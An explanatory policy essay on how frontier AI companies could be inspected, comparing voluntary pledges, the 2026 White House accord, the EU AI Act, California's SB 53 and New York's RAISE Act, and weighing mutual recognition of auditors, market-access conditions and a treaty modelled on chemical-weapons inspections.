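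Even a perfect count of chips would become less useful over time. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep the same protection, the draft agreement's limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, so inspectors would have to examine researchers' work as well as how chips were used.

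## What access do AI companies give outsiders now, and could it become an international duty?

No international inspector has a right to enter an AI laboratory today. Outsiders get access because companies invite them, or because European law or US state law requires companies to hand over certain documents or models. Most of these laws are new. The invitations are even newer, and companies can withdraw them.

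### What the companies have promised

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to put outside safety evaluators inside the company. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, reports that they will get desks, badges and access to the company's training and safety procedures. Evaluators had worked with AI companies before, but usually with limited access and often remotely. Anthropic's evaluators can publish their main findings without its editorial control and say what the company refused to show them. This second right is valuable because a clean report means little if readers don't know how much the evaluators saw.

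Anthropic still picks the evaluators and could end the arrangement. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman expressed support within hours, but Ough points out that AI companies have not always kept such promises. OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" safety unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year. Ough also suggests that this plan might last longer because it could help the companies avoid legislation.

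Seventeen days later, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord at the White House. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The signatories added that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

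The companies agreed on the accord's first dates in December with a White House task force that had adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. By the end of 2026, each company is to hire its auditor, set up an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due on 31 January 2027, so an auditor could start work a month before it has definite standards to audit against. The companies also aim to hold the first board reviews by 31 January. They set no date for finishing the audits or publishing the results.

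American law offers a weak way to enforce such promises. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives customers by breaking a public commitment. But Duball noticed that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the commission.

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), leading developers voluntarily promised to let outsiders red-team their models, which means attacking them to find weaknesses. The developers intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. Three years later, Congress had still not agreed on a law, and the White House was again collecting voluntary promises.

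### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, covers general-purpose models on the EU market and sets stricter rules for those that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

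The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from a developer. If the documents don't show whether the company is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The company may have to give access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, and provide source code. The AI Act does not expressly let officials search the company's offices, as they can in a competition case.

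A developer that refuses access to its model can face a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognised way to comply and generally calls for developers of the riskiest models to use outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025.

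California's AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, each time they release a new frontier model, disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing it, though they do not have to use any. They must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and regularly send it a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The EU's rules may not cover unreleased models, because they depend largely on what a company puts on the market.

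*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the idea behind SB 53, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies get powers to check it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

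| Arrangement | Who chooses the examiner? | What can outsiders see? | What becomes public? | What follows a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge | Anthropic | Offices, training and safety procedures | Evaluators' main findings, including any gaps in access | Bad publicity |
| White House accord | Each company | Whatever the company shows its auditor | No date set for publishing findings | No announced penalty |
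| EU AI Act | The Commission | Documents, the model and, if necessary, source code | Limited, because officials must protect trade secrets | Fine of up to 3% of turnover; possible withdrawal of the model |
| California's SB 53 | The company, if it uses one | Published frameworks; incident and risk reports for state officials | Frameworks and model reports, with secrets removed | Up to $1 million for each violation |
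| New York's RAISE Act | The company, if it uses one | Published frameworks; incident reports for state officials | Frameworks, with secrets removed | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

The EU could fine a company with $100 billion in annual revenue up to $3 billion for refusing to give it access to a model. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

### Who should pick the auditor?

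Both Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for laws that go further than the White House accord. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes requiring developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that the evaluator could not have financial ties to the developer, and that a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from seeking out a lenient one.

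It matters who assigns the evaluator, because even one with no other connection to a company has a reason to please it if the company can hire someone else next year. Under the White House accord, each AI company hires its own auditor. The same arrangement produced many false pollution reports in Gujarat.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes yearly audits by an independent third party that the developer hires. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office, would certify the assessors who carry out separate technical assessments. CAISI would also test the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. The government would therefore have good information about these models but very little control over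 them. Congress could weaken the system just by cutting CAISI's budget, since a badly funded CAISI would miss more deadlines.

OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Companies would then have one set of rules, but if Congress wrote weak ones, California could not impose stricter ones.

### What governments wanted in autumn 2026

In July 2026, all the members of the United Nations met for the first time specifically to discuss AI governance, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). By September, some leaders had called for mandatory testing before release and for qualified evaluators with enough access to assess the risks (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They also asked UN members to explore an international institution "able to set standards,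 enable verification, and convene states" when AI reached certain levels of ability.

Leaders and ministers of 21 countries had signed the call by 22 September, along with the head of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as the main absentees. The call is also vague. It addresses its demand for mandatory testing to companies without naming a government that would require the tests, and an institution that "enables" verification would not have to employ any inspectors.

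The next day Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, briefed the UN Security Council. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Amodei warning that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone and that governments would have to cooperate.

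Britain, France and Japan joined a different group in November. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a standard format for publishing non-sensitive findings, and a shared public repository. Developers also committed to having a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.

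The Paris signatories include more of the countries and companies that matter, but they promised less on access. Developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice, so a company could keep the promise by doing what it already does. Instead of the international institution proposed in September, the signatories will explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help with reporting incidents. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX all signed the White House accord but did not sign in Paris.

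The United States signed neither statement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The administration is also wary of regulation at home. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the accord came out, the vice president praised it for favouring work with AI companies over regulating them.

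China did not sign either, though it has been more willing to discuss global rules. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, and China offered to host it in Shanghai. The proposal emphasised sharing the technology with poorer countries more than checking what companies do with it. China might accept a new institution but still refuse to let foreigners into its laboratories.

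Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's G20 presidency, Stanciuc reports. The G20 is a sensible place to try because the United States and China both belong to it. But it works by consensus and cannot make binding law, so governments would still have to write a treaty even after a successful summit.

### Rules that leave a record

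In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), the American law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue that governments could put workable limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI into such an agreement, in ways that allow for verification, reporting and independent audits.

Their approach applies to how a company makes and releases a model, which is easier to check than whether the model is safe. Competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, but they are much less likely to disagree about whether a named manager approved a training run, whether the required tests took place before release, or whether the company reported an incident on time. Each step can leave a dated record, and an auditor can compare it with the computer logs and ask the people involved.

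This resembles the way chemical inspectors check a declaration against a plant's invoices, and it is just as poor at finding a project the company never disclosed. A company could also follow every rule and still produce a dangerous model, because nobody yet knows which steps are enough to prevent that. Rules about process are therefore a good basis for an audit, but inspectors would still need to test models and count chips.

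### The case against an international inspectorate

The best argument against an international inspectorate is that it would be slow, prone to leaks and add little to what a few national regulators could do. Most frontier companies are in the United States or China. A regulator in either country can already get warrants, impose fines and hire people with security clearances. An international body would need permission from those two governments to do anything there, and every other member would want a say in its budget, staff and methods.

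Protecting trade secrets is a bigger problem in inspecting AI companies than in inspecting chemical plants. Almost any government with enough chips would benefit from a leading AI company's training methods, while few would have much use for a British plant's method of making flame retardant. The more nationalities an inspectorate employs, the more spies will try to join it. Leaked training methods could also help others build dangerous models, spreading the risk that the inspectorate was meant to control.

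Speed is another difficulty, because diplomats would have to agree on tests for models that might be obsolete by the time the agreement took effect, while a national regulator can rewrite its tests in a week. Duball quotes Trump as objecting that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. An international body would also have to recruit from the same small group of experts as CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, which might leave all three weaker.

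This is a strong case against having a large global body judge every model, but it is much less convincing if governments want to limit what their rivals do. Neither the United States nor China would accept the word of the other's regulator that companies there were keeping to a limit on training, so an outsider has to check. That could be the other country's inspectors, as in the proposals for whole-lab inspection, or a small neutral team that checks only a few agreed facts. The objection also assumes that national regulators have real powers, which in the United States they mostly don't.

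### How a promise could become a duty

Suppose the French government wants to know whether a company in San Francisco is using an unreleased model safely in its own research. If the company has evaluators, they might publish something useful. California may hold a summary of the risks, but the law keeps it out of public records and has no procedure for sending it to France. The European Commission may have no power over a model the company has never offered in Europe. France could get a firmer right to know in several ways, but all of them need new law.

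A company could write its evaluators' access into the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53. The state can already penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, so the promise would become a legal duty without a new law. But the company could later change the framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons. To make the access permanent, California would have to amend SB 53 to require it. Under the US Constitution, the state also cannot make treaties, and it needs Congress's consent to make a binding agreement with a foreign country such as France.

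**Mutual recognition of auditors.** Governments could agree to accept reports from each other's approved auditors. OpenAI has asked for common standards that would let one audit count in several jurisdictions, and the Paris signatories want evaluation results to be comparable. Three legal acts are missing:

- Congress would have to require audits and give CAISI the power to certify auditors and remove bad ones. At present no federal law requires an AI company to hire one.
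- The European Commission would have to adopt rules for treating a certified American auditor's report as evidence under the AI Act. It can already appoint independent experts, so this is a fairly small step.
- The United States and the EU would have to agree to accept and share the reports, to protect the secrets in them, and to keep their audit laws in force. Without that last promise, either side could repeal its law and the duty would disappear.

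In 1998 the United States and the EU agreed to work towards recognising each other's inspections of medicine factories, but they did not trust each other's inspectors enough to make it work. They rewrote the arrangement in 2017, and by July 2019 the American regulator had accepted the inspectors of every EU country. The process took two decades, even though the two sides were allies and their inspectors already knew what a good factory looked like. Mutual recognition of AI audits is therefore a plausible route for Europe and the United States, but a poor one for the United States and China, because each would have to trust auditors that the other government had approved.

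**Governments can make access a condition of doing business.** The AI Act already works partly this way, since a developer that won't open its model can lose the European market. To see how the San Francisco company uses AI internally, the EU would have to amend the Act to cover unreleased models and office visits. It would then need American permission to send anyone to California, much as American audit inspectors needed an agreement with China before they could work in Hong Kong. If Britain, Japan and Canada passed the same law, a company would find it harder to give up all those markets than to admit an inspector. These governments would still need a treaty to oblige one another to keep the condition in place.

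The United States could attach a similar condition to the chips it controls. Since 2024 it has had a programme that lets approved foreign data centres receive advanced chips more easily if they accept terms that include visits by American officials. The Commerce Department could probably extend such terms by regulation, without Congress. This would give access only to American inspectors, and only to data centres abroad. To admit foreign inspectors to American data centres, Congress would have to create a licence for large data centres or training runs and make inspection one of its terms.

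**A treaty with national authorities.** This is the chemical industry's route, and the only one that could cover the United States and China on equal terms. It would need the most new law:

1. Governments would have to write a treaty that fixes which companies and computers it covers, what inspectors may see and what happens after a refusal. The September call and the Paris Declaration are political statements and create no such duty.
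2. Each country would have to ratify it. In the United States, that requires two-thirds of the senators present, or a law passed by both houses if the president chooses to treat it as an ordinary agreement.
3. Each country would have to give some office the powers of a national authority. CAISI is the obvious American candidate, but OpenAI was still asking Congress in June 2026 to establish it as a permanent institution with clear legal powers. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies.
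4. Each country would need an implementing law that requires companies to register and report, sets penalties large enough to matter and, in the United States, provides for warrants.
5. The members would have to set up and fund the inspectorate, give its staff legal protection and bind them to secrecy. It could then negotiate a facility agreement for each major site.

Some of this work could begin before a treaty exists. The companies that signed the White House accord could let their auditors use a common reporting format, and Congress could give CAISI its legal powers for purely domestic reasons. Britain could use its G20 presidency to get agreement on what counts as a large training run.

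The later steps are harder to speed up. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 with the industry's support, but international inspectors did not visit an American chemical company until 2000. On the same schedule, if governments signed an AI treaty at the end of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, inspectors would first visit AI companies in San Francisco in about 2034.
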